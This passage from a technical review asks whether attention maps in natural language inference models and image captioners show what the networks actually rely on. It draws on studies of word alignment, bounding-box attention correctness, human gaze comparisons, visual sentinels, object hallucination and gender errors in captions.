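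Other SNLI results give further reason not to infer word matching from accuracy. The feature classifier of Bowman and colleagues compared words across the two sentences without attention weights, using a separate feature for each pair of words with the same part of speech. The results table on the Stanford NLP Group's *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus* page includes a 2018 model that encoded the two sentences separately and had no word-to-word grid. It scored 87.4%, almost four points higher than word-by-word attention. Attention between the sentences does seem to have helped, since the best single models that used it scored about 89% that year.

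Later models have surpassed all of these scores. The highest in the table is 93.1%, from 2021, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses a small pretrained network with 89.3% accuracy as a baseline.

The two-way model runs the same network a second time with the sentences swapped, which produces a second grid with premise words as its rows. Rocktäschel and colleagues suspected that this did not help because entailment has a direction. "Dog" entails "animal" but not the reverse, so using the same parameters both ways may interfere with training. The two models are nearly equal in accuracy, but one produces a single grid for each decision and the other produces two, and it is unclear how a reader should combine them.

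### What the maps looked like

When attention came only from the last hidden state, the clearest examples involved one or two words. In a pair that contrasted "blue" with "pink", the weights favored "pink", the color of a coat in the premise, over "yellow", the color of a toy, so they did more than pick out color words. In another pair, the weights fell on words involved in a contrast between swimming in a lake and frolicking on grass. The weights were close to even on longer and more complicated premises, and Rocktäschel and colleagues concluded that a single row of weights was too limited when the label depended on several words.

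The word-by-word grids were more detailed. When the hypothesis only reordered the words of the premise, high weights still linked the matching words. The weights matched "trashcan" with "garbage can" and were mostly low on the clause "which also has a rope leading out of it", which was irrelevant to the label. They also matched "airplane" with "aircraft", and "kids" with both "boy" and "girl". Some matches went beyond synonyms, such as "snow" with "outside" and "mother" with "adult".

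These are good matches, and a person asked to match words between the two sentences would probably choose many of the same pairs. They support a version of the location claim, in which the weights fall on the premise words that correspond to a given hypothesis word. But a high weight does not show how two words are related. It looks the same whether the pair belongs to an entailment, as "snow" and "outside" might, or to a contradiction, as "blue" and "pink" might.

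In *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models*, Ghaeini, Fern and Tadepalli (2018) examined ESIM, a later classifier that also aligns the two sentences by attention. They paired the premise "A kid is playing in the garden" with three hypotheses, in which the kid is taking a nap in the garden (contradiction), having fun there with her family (neutral), or simply having fun there (entailment). ESIM labelled all three correctly, but its attention maps were fairly similar. They showed how the sentences lined up, but not how the alignment affected the label. When Ghaeini and colleagues instead calculated the gradient importance of each attention score, the results for the three hypotheses differed clearly. For the nap, the important scores included those linking "is playing" with "taking a nap", and for the neutral hypothesis the score linking "kid" with "her family" stood out.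 They showed this for only a few sentence pairs, but one such set is enough to prove that similar maps can go with different labels.

Word order causes a related problem. Bowman and colleagues tested their models on a premise in which a man wearing padded arm protection is bitten by a German shepherd dog, with the hypothesis "A man bit a dog". All the models wrongly chose entailment. These models had no attention maps, but a map for this pair could easily look perfect, with "man" matched to "man", "bit" to "bitten" and "dog" to "dog". Finding the premise's words in the hypothesis helps only if the new order keeps the meaning. By 2017, Zhao, Huang and Ma, in *Textual Entailment with Structured Attentions and Composition*, had described attention models of this type as computing soft word alignments and objected that they ignored syntax. "Soft word alignment" is a more modest description than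 "reasoning", and it fits the published grids well.

Rocktäschel and colleagues also reported that when the two sentences were unrelated, the attention weights fell on function words, such as articles and prepositions. Softmax makes the weights sum to one, so the model had to put weight somewhere even when no word was relevant. Rocktäschel and colleagues thought that the last hidden state probably dominated the decision in these cases. If so, the network can reach a label while its attention map is largely irrelevant. A reader might suspect this on seeing most of the weight on "the" and "of", but would have no warning if the map showed sensible matches.

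### Hand-picked examples

Unlike Xu and colleagues, Rocktäschel and colleagues explained how they chose their examples. For each model, they drew ten sentence pairs at random from the validation set and picked examples from those ten by hand. They discuss seven word-by-word grids, six successes and one failure. Even if the other three grids were all bad, six of the ten random pairs had maps they considered good, so good maps were not rare. But with only ten pairs, the true rate of good maps could plausibly be anywhere between about a quarter and nearly nine tenths.

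A later, larger comparison gave less favorable results, though it tested a simpler kind of attention. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot, 2025) used e-SNLI, a version of the corpus in which people highlighted the words that explain each label. Its network scored the words of each sentence against a single vector for the other sentence, so it resembles the one-row model more than the word-by-word one. On the test pairs labelled entailment, the attention weights were only loosely related to the highlights and fell mostly on determiners, punctuation and other uninformative words. A simple calculation of word similarity that excluded common function words matched the highlights better than attention did.

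The highlights are an imperfect standard because the annotators were told to concentrate on non-obvious words and leave out parts of the premise that the hypothesis repeats exactly. A weight that correctly matched "women" with "women" could therefore count as a mistake. Better agreement with the highlights would not settle the influence claim either. In three much larger language models, *ICE* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.016 to 0.033) between how well attention agreed with the e-SNLI highlights and how faithful it was.

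### The route around attention

Before describing their maps, Rocktäschel and colleagues warned that interpretations based on attention weights "have to be taken with care", since the model does not have to rely only on what attention supplies. This is because, in step 4, the classifier receives the last hidden state **h**ₘ alongside the attention summary **r**ₘ. That hidden state can contain information about both sentences, because the second LSTM started from the stored contents of the first. The conditional encoder, which had only the hidden state to work from, labelled 80.9% of pairs correctly. This shows that a very similar network could make most of its correct decisions without attention, but it does not measure how much the attention model relied on its hidden state, since training may have led that model to use the state differently.

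In *Learning Natural Language Inference with LSTM*, Wang and Jiang (2015) of Singapore Management University rebuilt the model to compare it with their own. The rebuilt model did not pass the premise's stored contents to the second LSTM, so information about the premise could reach the classifier only through the attention summary. It scored 82.6%, compared with 83.5% for the original, though it also had different word vectors and a larger hidden state. So attention can supply nearly all the information about the premise that the classifier needs.

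That result gives some support to the influence claim, but only for the rebuilt model. The published maps came from the original, in which both routes were open. Even in the rebuilt model, the result concerns the attention summary as a whole. Different weights might have produced an equally useful summary, a possibility later researchers tested by altering the weights. The last hidden state also still supplied the hypothesis directly, and Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that a classifier can often identify an SNLI label from the hypothesis alone.

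All of this is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim about reasoning. The body of the paper warns that the weights may not account for the decision. If it is unclear whether the network used what its maps show, the maps cannot demonstrate its reasoning without further evidence. The warning is more reliable than the abstract's claim, but readers who know only the abstract and the pictures will have missed it.

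Two years later, Rocktäschel's doctoral thesis, *Combining Representation Learning with Logic for Language Processing* (2017), described the same model in more restrained language. It mostly replaced "reasoning over entailments" of words and phrases with "fine-grained comparison", which is closer to what the equations do, since the score in step 1 combines a premise vector with a hypothesis vector. It also described the preference for "pink" over "yellow" as showing "sensitivity to context" rather than the paper's "contextual understanding". The thesis kept the warning about attention weights, but it also kept some of the paper's ambitious language, reporting in its concluding chapter that the analysis confirmed "fine-grained reasoning patterns".

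### The match-LSTM

Wang and Jiang thought that the word-by-word model made its comparison too late. It compresses the premise into one summary before comparing it with the whole hypothesis, although a single mismatched subject can be enough for a contradiction and a match between two articles hardly matters. They added a third LSTM, the match-LSTM, which accumulates the results of the comparison word by word through the hypothesis. At each word, it takes in that word's hidden state and the weighted average of the premise computed for that word. The classifier receives only the match-LSTM's last hidden state.

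With 150 numbers in each hidden state, the match-LSTM scored 85.7%, compared with 82.6% for a rebuilt word-by-word model of the same size. With 300 numbers it reached 86.1%, the best result on SNLI at the time. Applying attention to the plain word vectors instead of the LSTM's hidden states lowered accuracy only to 85.3%. This variant's map is easier to interpret because the weight on "dog" multiplies only the vector for that word, whereas a hidden state for "dog" also contains information from the words before it.

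Wang and Jiang also added an empty position to the premise, represented by a vector of zeros, so that when a hypothesis word had no counterpart, the model could put its attention weight there instead of on an unrelated word. Their example premise was "A dog jumping for a Frisbee in the snow". In a hypothesis about an animal playing outside with a plastic toy, "animal" lined up with "dog" and "toy" with "Frisbee", while "is" went to the empty position. In a hypothesis about a cat washing its face, "cat" lined up with "dog" and "washes" with "jumping", while "face" and "whiskers" went to the empty position.

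Wang and Jiang defended the match between "cat" and "dog", which may look wrong. "Dog" is the closest word to "cat" in the premise, and comparing the two reveals the contradiction. On this view, the attention weights find the words to compare, and a later part of the network determines what the comparison means. The map then shows at most the first step, so they looked for the second in the match-LSTM's gates.

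The input gate controls how much new material enters storage. Its average value was 0.287 for common function words and 0.347 for other words, but 0.444 for "not", a function word that can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The forget gate, despite its name, preserves more of what is already stored when its value is high. Its average was 0.446 for entailment, 0.507 for neutral pairs and 0.536 for contradiction. In the cat example, its values stayed high from "his" onwards, after the mismatches at "cat" and "washes". Wang and Jiang proposed that the network retains important mismatches and lets good matches fade, and that the classifier predicts entailment by default if no mismatch remains.

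The forget gate averages cover the whole test set rather than a few chosen examples. But the gap of 0.09 between entailment and contradiction is smaller than the spread within either group (standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.17), so many individual pairs must have gate values that don't fit the pattern. An average over 150 gates also measures how much stored information is kept, not what that information is. The gates might have preserved the mismatch between cat and dog, or something else about the sentence. They respond to the hypothesis words themselves as well as to the comparison with the premise, and some words are much more common with one label than another, so the averages could differ between labels even if mismatches had little effect.

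The errors of the 86.1% model only partly fit the account. If entailment were the default, the model should label neutral and contradictory pairs as entailment when it overlooks a mismatch. It did mislabel more neutral pairs as entailment (340) than as contradiction (250), but it mislabelled fewer contradictions as entailment (159) than as neutral (255). Perhaps it often registered the mismatches in the contradictions it labelled neutral and misjudged how serious they were. That would be consistent with the account, but the error counts cannot show whether it happened.

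Ghaeini and colleagues later examined ESIM's gates more directly by calculating their gradient importance. ESIM has one LSTM layer before the attention step and another after it. For the hypothesis about a kid taking a nap, the earlier layer's gates had high importance at both "taking" and "in", while the later layer's importance was concentrated on "nap", the word that makes the hypothesis false. For the neutral hypothesis, the most important gates were at "with her family", the only part that the premise leaves open. Gradient importance connects the gates to the decision, which their average values cannot do. However, three hypotheses about one scene are too few to establish how the network usually works.

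## Do captioning maps match the object named and the places people look?

Researchers have compared attention maps with boxes that annotators drew around the things a caption mentions, and with the eye movements of people looking at the photograph. Soft attention matches both better than chance. But on human-written captions, most of the attention weight falls outside the box, and part of the match with eye movements arises because both tend toward the middle of the picture.

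### Weight inside the box

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2016), in *Attention Correctness in Neural Image Captioning*, made the count that Xu and colleagues had left out. They used Flickr30k Entities, a version of the caption dataset in which annotators had marked the noun phrases and drawn a box around the thing each phrase names. The attention correctness of a word is the share of its attention weight that falls inside the box:

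AC = Σ αᵢ, summed over the positions *i* inside the box

In their illustration, four cells inside the box have weights of 0.12, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.12, which add up to an attention correctness of 0.54. The remaining 0.46 lies elsewhere in the image. For the actual calculation, they first enlarged each 14 by 14 map to 224 by 224 pixels, because a box's edges seldom line up with those of the grid cells.

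Whether 0.54 is a good score depends on the size of the box. A captioner whose attention step had learned nothing would produce a uniform map, with the same weight everywhere. If the box fills 54% of the photograph, that map would also score 0.54. If the box fills 5%, the network has put more than ten times as much weight there as a uniform map would. Liu and colleagues therefore compared every score with that of a uniform map, which equals the box's share of the image.

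But the weights could beat the uniform map without following the words. A map that favored the middle of the picture for every word would probably beat it too, and Liu and colleagues did not report a score for one. They also did not swap maps within a caption, for instance by scoring the map for "dog" against the box for "frisbee", which would have shown how much of the gain depends on the particular word.

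Liu and colleagues' rule for scoring phrases also slightly favors the network. "A group of people" has one box but four maps, one for each word, and they kept the highest of the four scores because the location of the map for a word like "of" doesn't matter. This rule doesn't help a uniform map, which scores the same for every word, but it raises the score of maps that vary, even at random. If the four scores were 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, the rule would record 0.5 instead of the average, 0.4. They wrote that averaging instead did not affect their main conclusion, though the network's advantage over a uniform map was presumably smaller.

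### Results on Flickr30k

Liu and colleagues retrained the soft-attention captioner and scored it in two ways on 1,000 test photographs. The phrase counts below include some phrases they then dropped for having no box or a box that covered the whole image.

| Captions | Phrases | Uniform map | Soft attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 14,566 | 0.321 | 0.384 |
| Generated by the network, matched phrases only | 909 | 0.400 | 0.520 |

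For the first row, they ran the network on human-written captions, giving it the correct previous word at each step. This covers every noun phrase that has a box, but it puts the network at a disadvantage because the network computes its weights before it receives the next word. If the caption says "a boy with a shovel" but the network was about to write "bucket", its weights might fall on the bucket and count as a miss. The modest gain of 0.06 over the uniform map therefore partly reflects how well the network predicts what people will mention.

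The second row avoids this problem by using the network's own captions, but nobody had drawn boxes for those. Liu and colleagues therefore kept a generated noun phrase only if it appeared word for word in a human caption of the same photograph. In their example, the network writes "A dog jumping over a hurdle" and a person has written "A cat jumping over a hurdle", so they keep only "a hurdle". This left 909 phrases, fewer than one per photograph.

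Liu and colleagues confirmed by hand that the strict rule made the matches reliable, but the phrases it kept are not typical. The network and at least one person had to describe the object in identical words, so these are probably common objects with common names. Their boxes are also larger, covering 40% of the image on average instead of 32%. Most importantly, the rule excludes nearly every object that the network misnamed. Xu and colleagues had recommended the maps especially for understanding mistakes, such as when the network called a doughnut a clock, but we can learn very little about those from the score of 0.520.

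Liu and colleagues also divided the matched phrases into three equal groups by box size. The last column is for a version of the captioner they trained on the boxes.

| Box size | Uniform map | Soft attention | Soft attention trained on boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.120 | 0.248 | 0.368 |
| Medium | 0.373 | 0.537 | 0.612 |
| Large | 0.736 | 0.812 | 0.826 |

Small boxes test a map better than large ones, because almost any pattern of weights would score well on a large box. Soft attention puts about twice as much weight on the small boxes as an even spread would, which is good evidence that the weights respond to objects. But three quarters of the weight still falls outside, even though the boxes are fairly big (12% of the grid is about 23 cells, or roughly a five-by-five block). The brightest patch may well fall on the object, but the context vector for that word comes mostly from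 other parts of the photograph.

### Training the maps on boxes

To train the captioner on boxes, Liu and colleagues built a target map β for each word that had one. The target spreads its weight evenly over the box and is zero everywhere else. They then added a term to the training loss that penalizes the network when its own weights α differ from the target:

−Σᵢ βᵢ log αᵢ

For a box of four cells, each β inside the box is 0.25. With the four weights from the illustration, the term is 2.04. It falls to its minimum of 1.39 when each of the four cells has a weight of 0.25, which leaves no weight for the rest of the image. Words without a box, such as "is", contribute nothing.

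The training raised attention correctness from 0.384 to 0.433 on human-written captions and from 0.520 to 0.579 on generated ones. Small objects improved the most, but 63% of the attention weight for them still fell outside their boxes. Caption quality also improved slightly, with BLEU-4 rising from 20.1 to 21.0 and METEOR from 19.10 to 19.21.

COCO outlines objects in 80 categories but doesn't link phrases to boxes, so Liu and colleagues had to guess the attention targets. They matched each noun to any category whose name had a similar enough word vector. "Boy", for example, matches the outlines labelled "person". The method cannot tell a girl from a woman in the same photograph, because both are labelled "person", and at first it also matched "kitchen" with spoons and ovens. For such scene words, Liu and colleagues decided that the right target was even attention over the whole image. This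 is a sensible choice about what a good map should look like, but nothing in the captioner required it. BLEU-4 on COCO rose from 26.9 to 27.6.

A different design, from *Areas of Attention for Image Captioning* (Pedersoli, Lucas and colleagues, 2016), reached high scores without being given any boxes in training. The network chooses the word and the region together instead of computing the attention weights first. It scores every pair of a word and a region by adding three main quantities: how well the word fits the hidden state, how well the region fits the hidden state, and how well the word fits the region's appearance. The probability of "elephant" is then the sum over all regions, so a region that looks like an elephant raises it directly. The regions were boxes that the network learned to shift and stretch to fit the photograph.

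When Pedersoli and colleagues trained this model on Flickr30k captions, its attention correctness was 0.402 on human-written captions and 0.611 on its own. The captioner that Liu and colleagues had trained on boxes scored higher on the human-written captions (0.433), where both models are scored on the same phrases, but lower on its own (0.579). The lead of Pedersoli and colleagues' model on generated captions is hard to interpret, because each model's own captions determine which phrases are counted, and they gave no uniform baseline for theirs. If their matched phrases happened to name larger objects, some of the lead would come from that.

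### Where people look while describing a photograph

A bounding box marks where an object is, but people describing a scene also look at many other things. In *Human Attention in Image Captioning*, He, Tavakoli and colleagues (2019) tracked the gaze of five native English speakers as they looked at 1,000 photographs and described each one aloud in a sentence. The speakers looked at 96% of the objects they described, but described only 44% of the objects they looked at. A captioning model could therefore put all its attention weight on the objects it names, score very well on attention correctness, and still match human gaze poorly.

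He and colleagues compared the soft-attention captioner with these people by averaging its maps over all the words of a caption and scoring the result with normalized scanpath saliency (NSS). NSS rescales a map to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the points where people looked. A map unrelated to gaze scores about 0. Soft attention scored 1.13, well above chance. SalGAN, a network that predicts where people look in an image, scored 1.62, although its training data came from people who were viewing images without having to describe them. SalGAN's lead was smaller on a second measure, which corrects for people's tendency to look at the center of an image (0.677 against 0.622, where 0.5 is chance).

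People spread their gaze more widely when they had to describe the scene than when they viewed it freely. The captioner's maps matched gaze during description no better than gaze during free viewing, where they scored 1.15. This counts against the comparison with human gaze on Xu and colleagues' project page, because any similarity between the weights and human gaze seems to have little to do with describing the scene.

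The test is hard on soft attention in one respect, because Xu and colleagues' training penalty pushes every cell towards the same total attention over a caption. The averaged map is those totals divided by the number of words, so a captioner that nearly satisfies the penalty could have a well-placed map for every noun and an almost uniform average. The result shows that the averaged map is a poor model of gaze, but not how well the map for a single word would match what a person looks at while saying that word.

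He and colleagues did examine timing, though not word by word. They divided the eye movements into half-second steps and compared them with the captioner's sequence of maps, using an alignment method that can stretch either sequence to find the best fit. The average distance was 0.8, on a scale from 0 for identical maps to 1 for no overlap. They concluded that the two patterns differ greatly over time, which is probably true, but they reported no distance between two people's eye movements for comparison. A person can look at only one or two spots in half a second, while soft attention always gives some weight to the whole image, so the overlap would be small even if the captioner followed the right order.

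They also found that for 78% of the regions people looked at while describing an image, at least one of 512 feature maps in VGG-16 responded strongly, before any attention was applied. VGG-16 is a close relative of the encoder that Xu and colleagues used. The test is lenient, because a match in any of the 512 maps counts. Still, it suggests that the cell vectors already contain much of the information about what is worth looking at, so the captioner may have this information even when its attention weights agree only weakly with people's gaze.

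### A near-uniform map that scores well

The most recent comparison seems at first to contradict He and colleagues. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze of 49 people on 200 COCO photographs. Twenty-two people described the scene, and 27 described what one person in the photograph was paying attention to. The researchers also trained four captioners on the same data, including one with a convolutional encoder, an LSTM and the same kind of soft attention as Xu and colleagues' model. Its maps had a rank correlation of 0.222 with individual people's gaze during description. The correlation between two people's gaze was only 0.248, so the captioner reached 89% of the correlation between people.

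Two further results make this figure much less impressive. A fixed map of where people looked in the other photographs, with no information about the photograph in question, reached 94%. People and captioners both favor the middle of the photograph. When Christian and colleagues removed what this fixed map could predict, the captioner's agreement fell to 54% of the human level, recalculated the same way. The remaining agreement is specific to the photograph and well above chance.

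The maps were also almost flat. Christian and colleagues converted the spread of each map into an effective number of cells, and the captioner's maps covered about 195 of 196, while people's gaze during description covered about 26. A rank correlation compares only the order of the positions, so a map can get a high score even if its differences are far too small to matter in the weighted average. These maps were averaged over a whole caption, which makes them flatter than the map for any one word. A plotting script that stretches every map from black to white would still draw them as a clear pattern of light and dark.

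The results of Christian and colleagues appear to conflict with those of He and colleagues mostly because the two studies used different measures and comparison models. Christian and colleagues compared the captioner with three older formulas for visual salience instead of a trained network like SalGAN. The captioner beat two of them on the description task and roughly tied with the third, which was nearly identical to the fixed center map. Neither study supports the idea that soft attention imitates how people look. The captioner's maps also changed less between the two tasks than people's gaze did. A photograph's two maps correlated at 0.75, compared with 0.66 for people.

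Newer designs did not always match gaze better. Christian and colleagues' captioners with transformer decoders reached 48% and 61% of the human level at description. A transformer has many attention heads, each with its own set of weights, and each figure is for whichever of 32 heads agreed best with people. Results differed widely between two vision-language models, which are large networks that take in images and text and produce text. The best head of Molmo 7B-D reached 94% before the correction for the center and 89% after it, while the best head of Qwen3.5 9B fell from 66% to 32%. Molmo has 784 heads, so one head that follows human gaze closely does not show that the model as a whole does.

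Work on question answering had already shown how much a bias toward the center of the image can affect these comparisons. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) gave people a blurred photograph, a question and its answer, and asked them to sharpen as few regions as possible so that someone else could answer from the result. The attention maps of networks trained on such questions had rank correlations of 0.25 to 0.26 with the maps of regions people sharpened. A saliency model that was not given the question reached 0.50, and the correlation between different people's maps was 0.62. Das and colleagues then removed every human map that correlated positively with a simple central blob. On the remaining photographs, the saliency model fell to −0.06 and the best attention network to 0.11, so the order reversed. This is an overcorrection, because removing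 all the centered maps is bound to hurt a predictor that favors the center, but it shows that the saliency model's lead depended on photographs whose human maps were centered. Das and colleagues also pointed out that people's maps are not the only acceptable ones. If the question asks which animal is in the picture, any region that contains the whole cat is sufficient, however large it is.

### Do better maps go with better captions?

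If well-placed weights help a captioner find the right words, photographs with better maps should have better captions. Liu and colleagues found this pattern when they divided the photographs with matched phrases into thirds by attention correctness. Captions in the highest third scored 28.1 on BLEU-4, compared with 26.1 in the middle third and 25.4 in the lowest. But He and colleagues found no such relationship when they compared captioners with human gaze. Across individual photographs, the rank correlation between a caption's CIDEr score and the captioner's agreement with gaze was 0.01 for location and −0.05 for timing.

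Both results can be right because they concern different kinds of agreement. Liu and colleagues measured how much of a noun's map lay on the object it names, while He and colleagues compared the average map for a whole caption with everything people looked at, including the many objects they never mentioned. In a photograph of a dog catching a frisbee, the maps for "dog" and "frisbee" could be nearly perfect while the average map matched gaze poorly because viewers had also looked at the bystanders' faces.

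The two studies also differ in their unit of analysis. Liu and colleagues compared averages over groups of at most about 300 photographs. Averaging hides the variation within each group, so a modest trend between groups is compatible with a weak relationship across individual photographs. He and colleagues looked for a relationship across individual photographs, where automatic caption scores are noisy, but noise alone is unlikely to explain a correlation as close to zero as 0.01.

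There is also reason to doubt that the trend across Liu and colleagues' thirds comes from map quality. They sorted the photographs by raw correctness, without subtracting the uniform baseline. A photograph with one large subject gets a high score almost automatically, and it is probably also easier to caption. The sample was also selective. The captioner scored 20.1 on the full test set, well below even the lowest third, so requiring a matched phrase had already removed many of the weaker captions. Sorting by the gain over the uniform map would have been a fairer test.

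The box-training experiment is better evidence because it compares captions of the same photographs. The gains of 0.7 and 0.9 BLEU-4 points suggest that better-placed attention weights help a little. The gains could also come from the extra information in the boxes, because the added loss changes the LSTM's hidden states as well as the attention weights.

Giving a captioner data on where people look has had similarly small effects. Sugano and Bulling (2016), in *Seeing with Humans*, used mouse movements over COCO photographs as a substitute for eye tracking and fed them into Xu and colleagues' attention step. When the model could use only the regions people had looked at, BLEU-4 barely changed, at 23.6 compared with 23.7 for the original. It rose to 24.5 when the model learned separate scoring parameters for the regions people had looked at and those they had not. The model got better at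 words for small objects, such as "kite" and "umbrella", and worse at some words for surroundings, such as "runway" and "fireplace". Captioning apparently depends on parts of the background that people take in without looking at them directly, so imitating gaze too closely would make a captioner worse.

Chen and Zhao (2019), in *Boosted Attention*, found an even looser connection. They weighted the image features by a prediction of what would catch a person's eye, then applied ordinary word-by-word attention. The CIDEr caption score on COCO rose from 106.2 to 112.2, although the same architecture without the pretrained prediction reached 111.1. The word-by-word maps had a negative correlation of −0.26 with the maps of what catches the eye. Chen and Zhao explain this as a division of labor between the two steps. In one photograph, the first step had emphasized a cat and the lower half of a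 stuffed animal, and the attention weights for "animal" fell on the upper half. Someone who saw only the attention map might conclude that the network had not used the most eye-catching part of the scene, when the first step had already emphasized it.

### Agreement with people and faithfulness

A captioning model trained only on captions gets no bounding boxes or gaze data. If its attention weights still concentrate on a small dog when it generates "dog", its features distinguish the dog from the surroundings and its scoring function uses that difference. The map can help locate the dog, but it does not establish that the weights on the dog caused the model to generate the word.

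Disagreement between the maps and people is just as ambiguous. A network that infers "boat" from the surrounding water would score close to zero on attention correctness if its weights fell on the water. Training it to put its weights on the boat would raise the score but might make the map less faithful.

Training on boxes makes this problem worse, because the added loss rewards placing weight inside the box regardless of what the decoder does with the context vector. In an extreme case, the decoder could write "surfboard" from the preceding words alone while the attention step still learned to place its weights on the surfboard. Liu and colleagues' captions improved slightly, so this probably did not happen in their network, but they did not test whether its words depended more on the boxed regions after the training than before. A match with the boxes now mainly shows that the training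 succeeded, since it no longer arises only from learning to write captions. The training makes the maps more plausible but leaves their faithfulness as uncertain as before.

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, tried to avoid this by matching gradient importance, rather than attention weights, to human maps. Gradient importance is closer to influence, so this training required the output to respond to the regions people considered relevant. The goal was for models to "rely on" those regions, not only attend to them. With human maps for 6% of the training data, their method outperformed the leading alternatives on question-answering and captioning tests designed to penalize models that guess from familiar wording. Gradient importance covers only very small changes to the input, but a network cannot satisfy this training if its output does not depend on those regions at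 all.

Recent vision-language models can attend to the right part of an image and still answer incorrectly. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used questions for which annotators had boxed the evidence in the image. In several model families, the deeper layers gave much more attention to the evidence than to the rest of the image, even when the model's answer was wrong. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended to the relevant details in altered pictures, such as animals with three legs, but still miscounted them, apparently because of what it had learned about normal animals. Many of these maps would score well on attention correctness, so a user who checked the map before trusting the answer would have been wrongly reassured.

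Attention that falls on the right part of an image can still be a useful lead for experiments. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) looked for attention heads in Qwen3-VL-8B that follow the part of a comic strip the model is describing, and selected the top 100 of 1,152. As the model described a six-panel strip, these heads' attention moved from panel to panel in step with the text. Gandikota and Bau treated this only as a correlation, and then forced the same heads to attend to a panel of their choice. The model's answer described that panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance. Redirecting randomly chosen heads did not have this effect.

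## Does the caption depend on the highlighted region?

To test whether the highlighted region influences the caption, researchers have masked parts of the image, deleted words from the caption and traced each word's score back to its inputs. Agreement with bounding boxes or human gaze cannot settle this question. In captioning models from the 2010s, many words depended heavily on the preceding text, and attention maps looked much the same whether or not the named object was in the photograph. In newer vision-language models, masking the most attended patches often changes the answer, but other methods are usually better at finding the patches that affect it.

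### Words that the preceding text predicts

After "talking on a cell", almost any captioner will write "phone", wherever its attention weights fall. Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Knowing When to Look*, built a captioner that can put attention weight on its own memory instead of the photograph. A learned gate extracts a vector called the visual sentinel from the LSTM's longer-term storage. The network scores this vector alongside the grid cells, and a softmax over all the scores gives the sentinel a weight β. The new context vector is

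**ĉ** = β**s** + (1 − β)**c**

where **s** is the sentinel and **c** is the usual weighted average of the cells. A high β means that the network relies on its memory, whereas in Xu and colleagues' gate a high β meant that it relied on the image.

Suppose there are three cells, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their weights relative to one another are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, as in the translation example. If the sentinel also has a score of 2, β is 0.40 and the image supplies 60% of the mixture. If the sentinel has a score of 5, β is 0.93 and the image supplies only 7%. As with Xu and colleagues' gate, the map over the cells looks the same in both cases.

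Lu and colleagues call 1 − β the visual grounding probability. In their examples it was above 0.9 for words such as "red", "doughnuts" and "snowboard", and low for "of". It was also fairly low for "phone", even though a phone is visible, because "cell" so often comes before it. The value for "a" was usually high at the start of a caption, where the network has to determine whether there is one object or several, and much lower in "on a table". It is harder to explain why "crossing" had a higher value than "cross", and "cross" a higher value than "crossed". Rankings of words by their values on COCO and on Flickr30k had a correlation of only 0.48, so a word's value depends a good deal on the training data.

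The sentinel improved captions, raising the CIDEr score on COCO from 102.9 to 108.5. But 1 − β does not cleanly separate the image from the text. The LSTM receives an average of the whole photograph along with each word, so the sentinel can contain visual information. The output layer also adds the hidden state to the mixture, so the preceding text can affect the next word even when β is 0. And β is itself an attention weight. The low value of 1 − β for "phone" implies that covering the phone would not remove the word from the caption, but Lu and colleagues did not test this.

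### Objects that are not in the photograph

If captioners rely on familiar phrases, they should sometimes name things that aren't there. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) measures how often this happens. Its metric, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), covers the 80 object categories outlined in COCO's photographs. A mentioned object counts as hallucinated if it is neither outlined in the photograph nor mentioned in any of its human captions. One version gives the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated, and another the share of captions with at least one such object.

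One captioner wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" for a photograph without a bench. One of the caption's three objects is hallucinated, so it scores 0.33 on the first version of CHAIR and 1 on the second. A different captioner left out the bench, yet its caption had a lower CIDEr score (0.54 compared with 0.87). Ordinary caption scores can therefore hide this kind of error. CHAIR is still used, for example in *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), which applies it to descriptions of up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words).

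In the models that Rohrbach and colleagues tested, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions named an object that wasn't in the image. One model described "a man standing on a beach holding a surfboard" when there was no surfboard. Nearly all the models hallucinated tables more than any other object, often after "sitting" or "on top of". Hallucinated objects tended to come late in the caption, at the sixth word of nine on average, when the model had more preceding text to predict them from.

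To find the source of the errors, Rohrbach and colleagues trained two simpler predictors, one that predicted objects from the image features alone and one that predicted the next word from the preceding words alone. For the caption "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", whose image contained no fork, the language-only predictor ranked "fork" first, while the image-only predictor's top guesses were a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. Captioners that hallucinated more tended to make errors consistent with the language-only predictor, while those that hallucinated less tended to make errors consistent with the image-only one. This is a pattern across a handful of models, so it doesn't prove that the preceding words caused any particular mistake.

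Rohrbach and colleagues also removed parts of one attention captioner and retrained it each time.

| Version of the captioner | CIDEr | Captions naming an absent object |
|---|---|---|
| With attention | 103.4 | 10.8% |
| Even average of the grid cells instead of attention | 99.7 | 14.2% |
| One ready-made vector for the whole image | 81.3 | 25.7% |

The second version processes each cell's vector before averaging, but its attention map would be flat. Access to the grid still accounted for 11.5 points of the 14.9-point fall in hallucination from the third version, and attention accounted for the other 3.4. Attention helps, but a captioner can do nearly as well without favoring any region. The result doesn't show how much the version with attention depended on its weights, because retraining lets a network make up for a missing part.

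### The right word from the wrong evidence

A correct word can also come from the wrong part of the image. In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) studied how captioners choose between "man" and "woman". Their COCO photographs showed about three men for every woman, and some objects appeared more often with one gender than the other. A network trained on them can often get the word right from a snowboard or a kitchen without using the person's appearance, but it will also get one gender wrong more often than the other. The standard captioner used a word for the wrong gender on 34% of photographs of women and 4% of photographs of men.

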